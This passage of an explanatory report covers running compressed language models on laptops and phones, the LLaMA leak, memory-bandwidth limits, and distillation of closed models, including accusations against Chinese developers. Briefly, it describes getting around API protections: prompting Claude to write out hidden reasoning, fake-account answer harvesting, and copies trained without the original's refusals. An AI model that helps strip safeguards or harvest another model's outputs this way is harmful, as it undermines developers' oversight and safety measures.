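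Dettmers and colleagues had noticed a possible cause in 2022. Outliers became more common as models got better at predicting text, and they tracked this improvement more regularly than they tracked model size. A small model trained on trillions of tokens may therefore be as hard to round as a much larger one trained on fewer. The two ways of saving memory partly conflict, because the more ability a developer fits into fewer weights, the more precisely those weights must be stored.

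Tests that require only short answers can understate the damage. At 3.64 bits, Llama-3.1-8B lost nine points on GSM8K but less than one on HellaSwag. A HellaSwag answer is a single choice among given endings, whereas a GSM8K answer takes several steps, and one wrong step can spoil it. Perplexity can also understate the damage. When Lin and colleagues rounded Llama-2-13B to 4 bits without any correction, its perplexity rose by only 2%, but its GSM8K score fell from 26.2% to 21.2%. With AWQ, the GSM8K score fell only to 25.3%.

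Longer tasks give a model more chances to make mistakes. If compression added a 0.01% chance of a serious mistake at each token, about 1% of 100-token answers would contain at least one, compared with 63% of 10,000-token answers. These numbers are only an illustration, since real mistakes are not independent and a model sometimes corrects them.

Ellis (2026), who runs a small software company, reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* that local Qwen models were useful but prone to endless loops and invented facts, especially after compression to fit a consumer graphics card. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, against 88.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Ellis still would not leave the Qwen model to work unsupervised. This is one user's experience, and the uncompressed model may have some of the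 same faults. But developers normally publish scores for the model at its original precision, so a home user should expect a heavily compressed copy to do worse, particularly on long tasks.

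## Running models on laptops and phones

A compressed LLaMA-13B was small enough for an ordinary laptop. To run it, people also needed Meta's weights and a program that worked without a data-centre processor, and they had both two weeks after Meta announced the model.

### From LLaMA to Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta would license the model for noncommercial use only and approve researchers case by case, partly to prevent misuse. As with OPT-175B, approved researchers received the weights, so Meta had to trust them all to keep the files private.

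On 3 March someone posted a link to the whole model on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users download a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would keep sharing its research despite the leak.

Meta's software for LLaMA required Nvidia hardware. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, which ran the model on a MacBook's main processor with the weights rounded to 4 bits. In *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, Gerganov described the program as "hacked in an evening". He had tested only the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. That version produced a token every 61 milliseconds, or about 16 per second.

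Other people ran it on their own devices within days. Willison ran the 7-billion-parameter model that night and the 13-billion one the next morning, on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. A reporter for Ars Technica ran the smaller model at a reasonable speed on a MacBook Air and found it impressive for that machine but not as good as ChatGPT, according to the article reproduced in Slashdot's *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your Laptop*.

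On 12 March Artem Andreenko ran LLaMA-7B on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobbyist computer with 4 GB of memory, at about 10 seconds per token. The next day Anish Thite ran LLaMA on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, as Willison recorded. At those speeds a 100-token answer takes about 17 minutes on the Pi and 43 minutes on the phone. The laptop runs were already usable, but the Pi and phone runs showed only that LLaMA could run on such devices.

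Meta (2023) sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice on 20 March, 17 days after the leak. Meta named one repository, llama-dl, and alleged that most copies of it also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. The notice did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

Volunteers kept improving llama.cpp. In April, Justine Tunney (2023) announced a change that made models load 100 times faster and halved their memory use. The program now let the operating system map the weights file directly into memory instead of making its own copy.

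On 6 June the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In the letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered offering an API instead. They accepted that open models help research and competition, but argued that Meta should have foreseen the spread of LLaMA. They also said that LLaMA would write a note from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Experts quoted by VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

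The senators seem right that a leak was foreseeable, given how many people wanted access. Meta had received more than 100,000 requests by July. On July 18, less than five months after LLaMA's restricted release, Meta stopped trying to choose who could run its models and released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) argued that outside developers would find and fix problems faster if they had the weights.

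### Why memory bandwidth limits speed

To produce one token, a computer has to read every weight the model uses, and it performs only two operations with each. Processors can do this arithmetic much faster than memory can deliver the weights. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a processor can read from memory per second, therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

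*How is LLaMa.cpp possible?*, a 2023 essay by Finbarr Timbers, gives the bandwidth of the M1 MacBook Air as 68.25 GB per second. LLaMA-13B takes up 7.3 GB at 4.5 bits per weight:

68.25 GB per second ÷ 7.3 GB ≈ 9 tokens per second

Reading the weights takes 107 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic takes only about 5 milliseconds, because it involves about 26 billion operations and the laptop's graphics processor can do up to 5.5 trillion per second. Doubling the processor's speed would therefore make almost no difference. Storing the weights in fewer bits speeds up generation because there is less to read. At 16 bits per weight, the same laptop could not exceed 2.6 tokens per second, even if it had enough memory for the model.

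For a phone, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) assumes a memory bandwidth of 77 GB per second and a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or 4 GB. This limits generation to 19 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Smaller models are faster. Google's Gemma 4 E4B reads about 4.64 billion parameters from memory per token, according to *RUBATO* (2026). At 4.5 bits each, that is 2.6 GB, so the same phone could generate at most about 30 tokens per second.

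Real speeds are lower. *RUBATO* estimates that 75% of the bandwidth is usable in practice, which would give the phone about 22 tokens per second. In *LazyWeights* (2026), a small Nvidia computer achieved only 40% to 64% of its bandwidth.

The maximum speed is much higher on a data-centre processor such as Nvidia's H100, which could generate up to 838 tokens per second with the 8-billion-parameter model. A company serving many customers can also read each weight once and use it for all their requests at the same time, which a single person chatting at home can't do. But someone who wants a thousand spam messages can get the same benefit on a home computer by generating them in batches. Processing tokens together is also why a computer reads a long prompt much faster than it writes an answer, since it has all the prompt's tokens from the start.

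Programs can get past the limit of one token per pass through the model's weights by guessing ahead. A small, fast predictor proposes the next few tokens, and the full model checks them together in one pass. If the guesses are right, that pass produces several tokens. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, found that this technique raised the speed of a 27-billion-parameter model from 18 to 32 tokens per second on a MacBook with Apple's M5 Max chip and 128 GB of memory.

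Speed matters more now than it did in 2023 because current models often generate long responses. In April 2026 a local Qwen model took 4 minutes 25 seconds to make one drawing for Willison, generating 6,575 tokens at almost 25 per second.

### The memory that a conversation takes up

The weights are not all that has to fit. For every token in the conversation, the model stores two lists of numbers in each layer, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for each new token. Sheng, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *FlexGen*, give a formula for the size of this cache. When each number takes 2 bytes, it amounts to:

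bytes per token = 2 lists × 2 bytes × number of layers × width of each layer

A model with GPT-3's design caches a key and a value for each token in each of its 96 layers. Each key or value has 12,288 numbers, stored at 2 bytes per number, so the cache takes 2 × 2 × 96 × 12,288 bytes, or 4.7 MB, per token. At GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, the cache takes 9.7 GB, more than a compressed LLaMA-13B.

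Newer models store much less per token, mainly because parts of a layer share the same keys and values. Alderson, who built an online calculator for the speed of local models, estimates that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 128 KB per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 1 GB. But people now give models whole folders of code, and 100,000 tokens would take 12.8 GB, nearly three times as much as the model's weights at 4.5 bits each.

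The computer also has to read this cache for every new token, so long conversations are slower. In the Llama example, the computer would read about 17 GB per token instead of 4.5 GB, and its maximum speed would fall by roughly three-quarters. Users can compress the cache as well as the weights. Sheng and colleagues stored both in 4 bits with negligible loss of accuracy.

### Mixtures of experts

The models described so far are dense, meaning that they use every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into many small blocks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. All the weights still have to fit in memory, but the maximum speed depends only on the weights the model reads for each token.

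Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B stores 35 billion parameters and reads about 3 billion per token. Its sibling Qwen 3.6 27B is dense and reads all 27 billion. At 8 bits per weight, the first reads about 3 GB per token and the second about 27 GB. Migdał ran both on the M5 Max laptop, with room for a conversation of about 65,000 tokens:

| Model | Memory used | Tokens per second | With guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
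| Qwen 3.6 27B (dense) | 41 GB | 18 | 32 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 44 GB | 93 | 105 |

The mixture-of-experts model reads a ninth as much data per token as the dense model but ran only five times as fast. The dense model read 27 GB 18 times a second, so the laptop's memory bandwidth was at least 486 GB per second. At 3 GB per token, that would allow the mixture of experts about 160 tokens per second. It probably fell short because choosing experts and other work take time too. Guessing tokens ahead also helped it less, presumably because different tokens need different experts, so checking several at once means reading more weights.

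Migdał judged the dense model better than the mixture of experts. When asked to build a game as a proper software package, the dense model did so on the first attempt, while the mixture of experts put everything in one file instead. This was a single trial, but it fits the usual expectation that, of two models of similar total size, the one that uses more parameters per token is more capable.

The design matters most for very large models. Migdał also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Compressed to between 2 and 4 bits per weight, it used 103 GB of memory and generated 33 tokens per second. A dense model that had to read about 100 GB for each token would have generated about five per second on this laptop. So by June 2026 one person could run a model far larger than GPT-3 on a laptop, although the laptop was one of the most expensive on sale.

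### Running models that don't fit in memory

A computer can keep part of a model in slower storage and fetch it when needed, a technique called offloading. The cost is time. *LazyWeights* adds a term to the bandwidth formula for the bytes that come from storage, which gives roughly:

seconds per token ≈ bytes read from memory ÷ memory bandwidth + bytes read from storage ÷ storage bandwidth

Storage is so much slower than memory that the second term soon outweighs the first. This may be why the Raspberry Pi took 10 seconds per token in 2023. LLaMA-7B's compressed weights took up 4.0 GB, as much as the Pi's entire memory, so the Pi probably had to keep rereading some of them from storage.

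*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long BLOOM-176B would take to generate each token with offloading, where the graphics card fetches the model's weights from elsewhere in the computer. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 176 GB. Fetching them from main memory at 32 GB per second, the fastest connection the paper considers, would take 5.5 seconds per token. Fetching them from a solid-state drive would take 22 seconds.

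FlexGen reduced the loading time per text by processing many texts at once. It loads a layer, uses it for every text in the batch, and then loads the next. Sheng and colleagues ran OPT-175B this way on a single 16 GB graphics card in a machine with 208 GB of main memory. The system generated about one token per second in total across 144 texts, and the full batch, at 32 tokens per text, took more than an hour. That is too slow for conversation but acceptable for processing documents overnight. The graphics card was modest, but few home computers have close to 208 GB of memory.

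Petals splits the model between volunteers' computers instead. Each volunteer keeps a few layers in graphics memory, and the user's computer passes only the numbers representing the text from one volunteer to the next over the internet. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), a follow-up, notes that sending these numbers over a slow network can be faster than loading layers from the computer's own memory. Borzunov and colleagues tested BLOOM on 14 machines in Europe and North America with gaming and workstation graphics cards, and got 0.83 tokens per second. So in 2022, before LLaMA existed, a group of people could hold a slow conversation with a GPT-3-sized model on such cards if enough of them kept their computers online.

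Mixture-of-experts models make offloading more practical because each token uses only a small part of the model. A program can keep the most-used experts in fast memory, leave the others in main memory or flash storage, and fetch one of those only when the router picks it.

In November 2026, the developer Edge0 released Edge0-145B, an open-weight model designed from the start to run on consumer hardware (Edge0, 2026). It has 145 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion per token. The company reports that it generates more than 80 tokens per second on a laptop, with peak memory use of 29 GB. It also reports that its earlier 35-billion-parameter model runs on an iPhone 18 Pro Max at more than 37 tokens per second, using about 2.5 GB of memory.

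Edge0 ran these tests itself. At 4 bits per weight, 10 billion parameters take up 5 GB, so 80 tokens per second on the laptop would mean reading 400 GB per second. That is possible on a machine like Migdał's if nearly all the experts the model needs are already in memory. But Edge0 also describes a library of experts that takes up about 40 GB of system memory, so 29 GB can't be the total memory use. The 29 GB may include only the memory that the graphics processor uses.

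The phone result would be the bigger advance. Even at 2 bits per weight, 35 billion parameters take almost 9 GB, so most of the model would have to stay in flash storage. As recently as August, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reported that no practical mixture-of-experts model yet existed for a phone with 8 GB of memory.

### What runs at home in late 2026

LLMCheck's *The local LLM leaderboard* (2026) lists 116 open-weight models that run on Apple computers, and marks each speed as published by a vendor or reviewer, reported by a user, or estimated from bandwidth. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which needs 24 GB of memory at about 4 bits per weight, ranked first in October. The list is useful for comparing models but contains mistakes. It lists GLM 5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, as needing 256 GB, but at 4 bits per weight the weights alone would take up 376 GB.

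The next table brings together speeds for the main kinds of home hardware.

| Device | Model | Memory used | Tokens per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | 8 billion parameters, 4 bits | 4 GB | up to 19 | Calculated ceiling, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* |
| iPhone 18 Pro Max | Edge0-35B | 2.5 GB | 37 | Vendor's claim, Edge0 |
| M5 Max laptop | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, 8 bits | 44 GB | 93 | Measured, Migdał |
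| M5 Max laptop | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2 to 4 bits | 103 GB | 33 | Measured, Migdał |
| Laptop | Edge0-145B | 29 GB | 80 | Vendor's claim, Edge0 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card | Qwen 3.6 27B, about 6 bits | 28 GB | 50 | One user's report, quoted by Migdał |

The gaming card ran the dense Qwen model almost three times as fast as the laptop, partly because the user had compressed the model further. It maintained that speed in a conversation of 123,000 tokens. But the card has only 32 GB of memory, so DeepSeek V4 Flash would not fit. Laptops with a lot of memory are better for big mixture-of-experts models, and gaming cards are better for smaller dense models.

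Phones are still limited to much smaller models than laptops. Apple's built-in model has about 3 billion parameters, and the 2026 flagships from Samsung, Google and Motorola support models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight. More heavily compressed models may raise that limit. LLMCheck lists Bonsai 27B, which has 27 billion parameters stored at about 1 bit each, as needing only 6 GB.

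### How reliable local models are in real work

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested more than 20 local models on about a million questions, half of them from real ChatGPT conversations. They report that local models could handle 88.7% of the questions. That figure assumes the user always picks the best local model for each question, which nobody can do perfectly in advance. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on an average of 71.4% across the four sets of questions, and it needs a computer with about 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough for a phone, succeeded on 49.6%.

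In one study, the share of questions on which local models equalled or beat the leading models rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. The upward trend is clearer than the exact level. The study's main tests used single questions, but many people now want a model to work through a long task by itself.

Users' reports from 2026 on such tasks are mixed. Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, used Gemma 4 26B-A4B for programming on a Mac with 64 GB of memory and estimated, without measuring, that it had about 75% of the accuracy and speed of the leading models. The work included splitting a script into modules and writing tests, tasks that Boykis considered impossible for local models six months earlier. The cache for these sessions grew until it filled the computer's memory.

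By June 2026, Gerganov, who wrote llama.cpp, was using Qwen 3.6 27B almost every day for "small mundane tasks", according to a quotation published by Willison. In March he had warned that local set-ups pass each request through a chain of programs from different developers, and that something in the chain was very probably subtly broken. Some failures that people blame on a local model may therefore come from the software around it.

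Ellis would not leave a local Qwen model unsupervised but still found it worth having. The workstation card Ellis bought to run it paid for itself within two or three months. Ellis also thinks benchmark scores overstate these models' abilities, because SWE-bench Verified consists of Python problems, while most of the company's work is in another language and on concurrent systems.

So far, local models seem dependable for answering questions and for small jobs that someone checks, but much less dependable for long unsupervised work. They are already good enough for someone who wants to write spam or fake reviews and can throw away the bad samples.

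The memory shortage is raising the prices of new phones and computers, but the machines people already own become more useful as models improve. The Mac on which Boykis ran a coding agent in 2026 dates from 2022 and has an M2 chip and 64 GB of memory. In March 2023, Willison's laptop, with the same amount of memory and the same generation of chip, could at best continue a text about as well as GPT-3.

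## Training on another model's answers

The LLaMA models that people ran on laptops in March 2023 could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. Three days after llama.cpp came out, Stanford researchers published a version of LLaMA-7B that followed instructions much better. They trained it on answers from one of OpenAI's closed models. This technique, called distillation, needs nothing from the stronger model except the text it returns to users.

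### How distillation works

The developer usually starts with an open-weight model that someone else has already trained on a large amount of text. This model is called the student, and the stronger model that supplies the answers is called the teacher.

1. The developer collects prompts, such as exam questions or requests for computer code. Another model can write these too.
2. It sends each prompt to the teacher and records the answer.
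3. It discards answers that are wrong or badly written, if it has a way to recognise them.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers.

The last step repeats the student's original training procedure on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. Developers also train new models on answers from their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this practice, known as distillation, a legitimate method that leading companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their models.

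A company that owns the teacher can use more than its answers. Suppose that after "The weather today is", the teacher gives "sunny" a probability of 50%, "cold" 30% and "wet" 20%. A recorded answer contains only one of these words. With the full probabilities, the developer can train the student to minimise:

−(0.5 × log p(sunny) + 0.3 × log p(cold) + 0.2 × log p(wet))

Here p is the student's probability for each word. The sum is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so a single example conveys all three of the teacher's probabilities. Someone who saw only the answers would need about 400 of them to estimate the 50% probability to within five percentage points. Most APIs hide these probabilities, so a rival normally has to work from answers alone.

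### Alpaca

To make Alpaca, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They showed these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and had it produce 52,000 more for less than $500, or about a cent each. Training LLaMA-7B on them took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100. The price was this low because Meta had already paid for most of the training, using roughly 3,000 times as much processor time to create LLaMA-7B.

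Five of the student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 in a blind test. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be from 43% to 58%, but even that range is remarkably close to parity for a model that fits on a phone. The test covered only single requests, such as writing an email or a social media post. Taori and colleagues also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more readily than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the city lost that status in 1974.

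The team put a public demo online and later took it down, citing the cost of running it and the weaknesses of its content filters. By then the training data and the recipe were public, so anyone with LLaMA's weights could make their own Alpaca without the filters. Taori and colleagues had expected this. They thought publishing the recipe was the riskier step, because it revealed how easy the process was, and that releasing the data as well made little further difference.

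OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. Stanford restricted Alpaca to academic research partly for that reason, but the terms could not prevent someone willing to break them from repeating the process.

### Copying style without ability

Some people took results like Alpaca's to mean that closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of training text.

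Most of that text came from conversations that users had posted on a sharing website, and the rest from a published collection of ChatGPT answers and public chat servers. The team could therefore gather its main dataset without sending OpenAI any requests, so OpenAI could not have stopped it by closing an account.

About 70 paid raters compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and judged around 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of exam knowledge, factual questions and programming, the copies did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse. Starting from a larger model helped, but adding more conversations didn't.

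The copies had learned to write confident, well-organised answers in ChatGPT's style. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, one copy produced an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors. This casts doubt on Alpaca's 90 wins, since its judges had also compared answers by reading them.

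Gudibande and colleagues had more success with a narrow task. They trained LLaMA on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts found on Wikipedia, and its score on the test quickly approached ChatGPT's. They concluded that imitating one skill is feasible, but matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and varied set of answers or a better starting model.

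### Reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning. The model tries each problem many times, software checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A first version trained only this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

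*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, including its written reasoning. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on these smaller models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
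| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

DeepSeek compared its distilled models with other models, not the ones it had started from, so there is no exact "before" score. The nearest is 7.9% on AIME for an earlier Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 55.5% for the distilled one. Some of that difference comes from improvements in Qwen's own training. The two 32-billion-parameter models are a cleaner comparison because both began as the same Qwen model. One scored 72.6% after training on R1's answers, while the other scored only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

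Several things probably made this work so much better than imitating ChatGPT. A recorded answer of "204" to a mathematics problem doesn't show how to find it, whereas R1's reasoning shows each step, including mistakes and how to recover from them. Software can also check a mathematical answer, so the developer can discard failed attempts before training. DeepSeek used far more text as well. Even at only 1,000 tokens per example, its dataset would be more than five times as large as the biggest one Gudibande and colleagues tried. Finally, the Qwen models were much stronger than LLaMA to begin with.

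The result is broadly consistent with the earlier study. Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to work when it concentrated on skills that apply to many problems and started from a good model, and DeepSeek did both. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at mathematics but scored only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. GPQA questions also require scientific knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

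Like LLaMA-7B, the 7-billion-parameter student fits on an ordinary laptop once compressed, but it can be slow. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of competition problems. A student that wrote as much would take about nine minutes per problem at 16 tokens per second, the speed at which Gerganov's MacBook ran LLaMA-7B in 2023.

All six students scored below R1 on these three tests. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning. On this evidence, distillation mainly helps weaker models catch up with stronger ones that already exist.

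### Accusations against Chinese developers

DeepSeek was free to distil R1 because it owned the model. The dispute is over whether Chinese developers have also distilled closed American models without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

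These details are specific, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same activity. But Anthropic published no logs that outsiders could check. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

Other accusations followed the same pattern. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In April, a White House memo accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen team had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against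 Claude*). By September, Anthropic's count for Alibaba was 151 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The broadest official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory published by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it lists the American models and the skills each company supposedly copied, but it does not show how the agencies know this.

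Parts of those lists are odd. The advisory says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and an earlier model, V3, between late 2024 and mid-2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, so they can't have contributed to the R1 of January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published. These errors are a reason not to rely on the details, though they don't show that the main accusation is false.

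The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run newspaper Global Times by the time it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation common practice and said Anthropic was trying to hold back competitors. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. When US officials accused Moonshot of copying Claude for its Kimi K3 model, several researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

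DeepSeek said in its R1 paper that it had trained the underlying model, V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base might therefore have learned from them indirectly. This is plausible, given how many ChatGPT conversations people post online. But DeepSeek's account covers only the first stage of training, and developers normally do deliberate distillation later.

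There is less evidence for the accusation against GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, the company formerly called Zhipu AI that paid for GLM-130B's training. In cybersecurity tests by the software company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading American models. Graphistry's researchers suggested that it might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Similar scores can't establish where an ability came from. The agencies later said that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also reports. If that is true, Graphistry's suggestion is more likely but still unproven.

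At least some Chinese developers probably collected answers from closed models on a large scale, since several American companies reported it separately. How much this helped them is much less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure it. Measuring it properly would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do.

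### What an API gives away

Offering a model only through an API keeps its weights private, but every answer the developer sells can be used to train another model. A rival who collects enough answers can use them to teach an open-weight model some of the original's skills. Once that model is public, the original developer's controls no longer cover those skills. Anthropic also argues that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, because the copy's developer chooses which abilities to train and can leave out the refusals.

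Anyone training on another model's answers still needs a good starting model and the computing power to train it. Developers can also make their models' answers harder to collect or less useful for training, though each method has drawbacks for ordinary customers.

Terms of use that ban training competing models give the developer grounds to close accounts or sue. The ban works best against companies with something to lose in courts in the developer's country. Honest researchers and businesses also obey it, so they give up uses that may be harmless.

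Developers can verify customers' identities and look for groups of accounts that act together, but this is difficult when there are many accounts. The 29 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba average about 1,150 per account, or roughly 20 a day over two months, as many as an ordinary user might send. Anthropic says one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with real customers' requests. Resellers had exploited its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on those groups, who now have more trouble getting access. Closer monitoring also reduces privacy. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that even with these checks, a developer can't easily stop rivals from buying conversations that other customers have already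 had.

**Hidden reasoning.** A developer can hide a model's full reasoning and return only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. DeepSeek's results suggest that the hidden text is the most valuable for training another model. But hiding it makes answers harder for users to check and leaves researchers with less to study. The defence is also incomplete. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

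**Altered answers.** The three US agencies recommend subtly changing the responses sent to suspected distillers so that the responses are less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would unknowingly pay for worse answers. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies already test the answers they collect for signs of tampering.

These measures work only if the developer controls access to the teacher model. R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, record its complete reasoning and use its full next-token probabilities without opening an account. A closed developer that hides its model's reasoning can therefore protect only the abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

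## How long a capability takes to reach home hardware

Withholding a model's weights delays wider access to its abilities, and the length of the delay depends on how fast other developers catch up. The open-weight lag runs from the day a leading model first has an ability to the day people can download a model that also has it. The home lag starts on the same day but lasts until such a model fits on consumer hardware, so it is at least as long.

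### Both lags for GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. Meta announced OPT-175B, its replica of GPT-3, 23 months later (the open-weight lag), and Willison ran LLaMA-13B on his laptop a little over 33 months after the paper (the home lag).

OPT-175B was neither freely available nor quite as good as GPT-3, so other events could also mark the end of the open-weight lag:

| Event | Date | Months after GPT-3 | Who could get the weights | Compared with GPT-3 |
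|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta announces OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 | Approved researchers | Slightly worse |
| BigScience releases BLOOM | July 2022 | 25–26 | Anyone | Worse |
| Tsinghua releases GLM-130B | August 2022 | 26–27 | People who applied | Probably better |
| LLaMA-13B leaks | 3 March 2023 | 33 | Anyone | About as good |
| LLaMA-13B runs on a laptop | 11 March 2023 | 33 | Anyone | About as good |

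If the open-weight lag is measured to the date when anyone could download a model as good as GPT-3, it ended with the LLaMA leak, eight days before the home lag ended. The two dates are close because LLaMA-13B was small to begin with.

The starting date is uncertain too. If OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months, as Cottier estimated, both lags were four months longer.

### Leading models on one gaming card

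Epoch AI measured the home lag for newer models in August 2025, in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*. It took the best gaming card of each period as its standard, first Nvidia's RTX 4090 with 24 GB of memory and then the RTX 5090 with 32 GB. To work out the largest model each card could hold, it added up three uses of memory:

memory needed = weights + cache for the conversation + other software

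The team allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of 4-bit compression. They also set aside about 6.6 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for other software. That left room for about 27 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090.

It then collected the scores of the best open-weight models within those limits and of the best models of any size. It fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time. The lag is the average distance between the two lines, in months.

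| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
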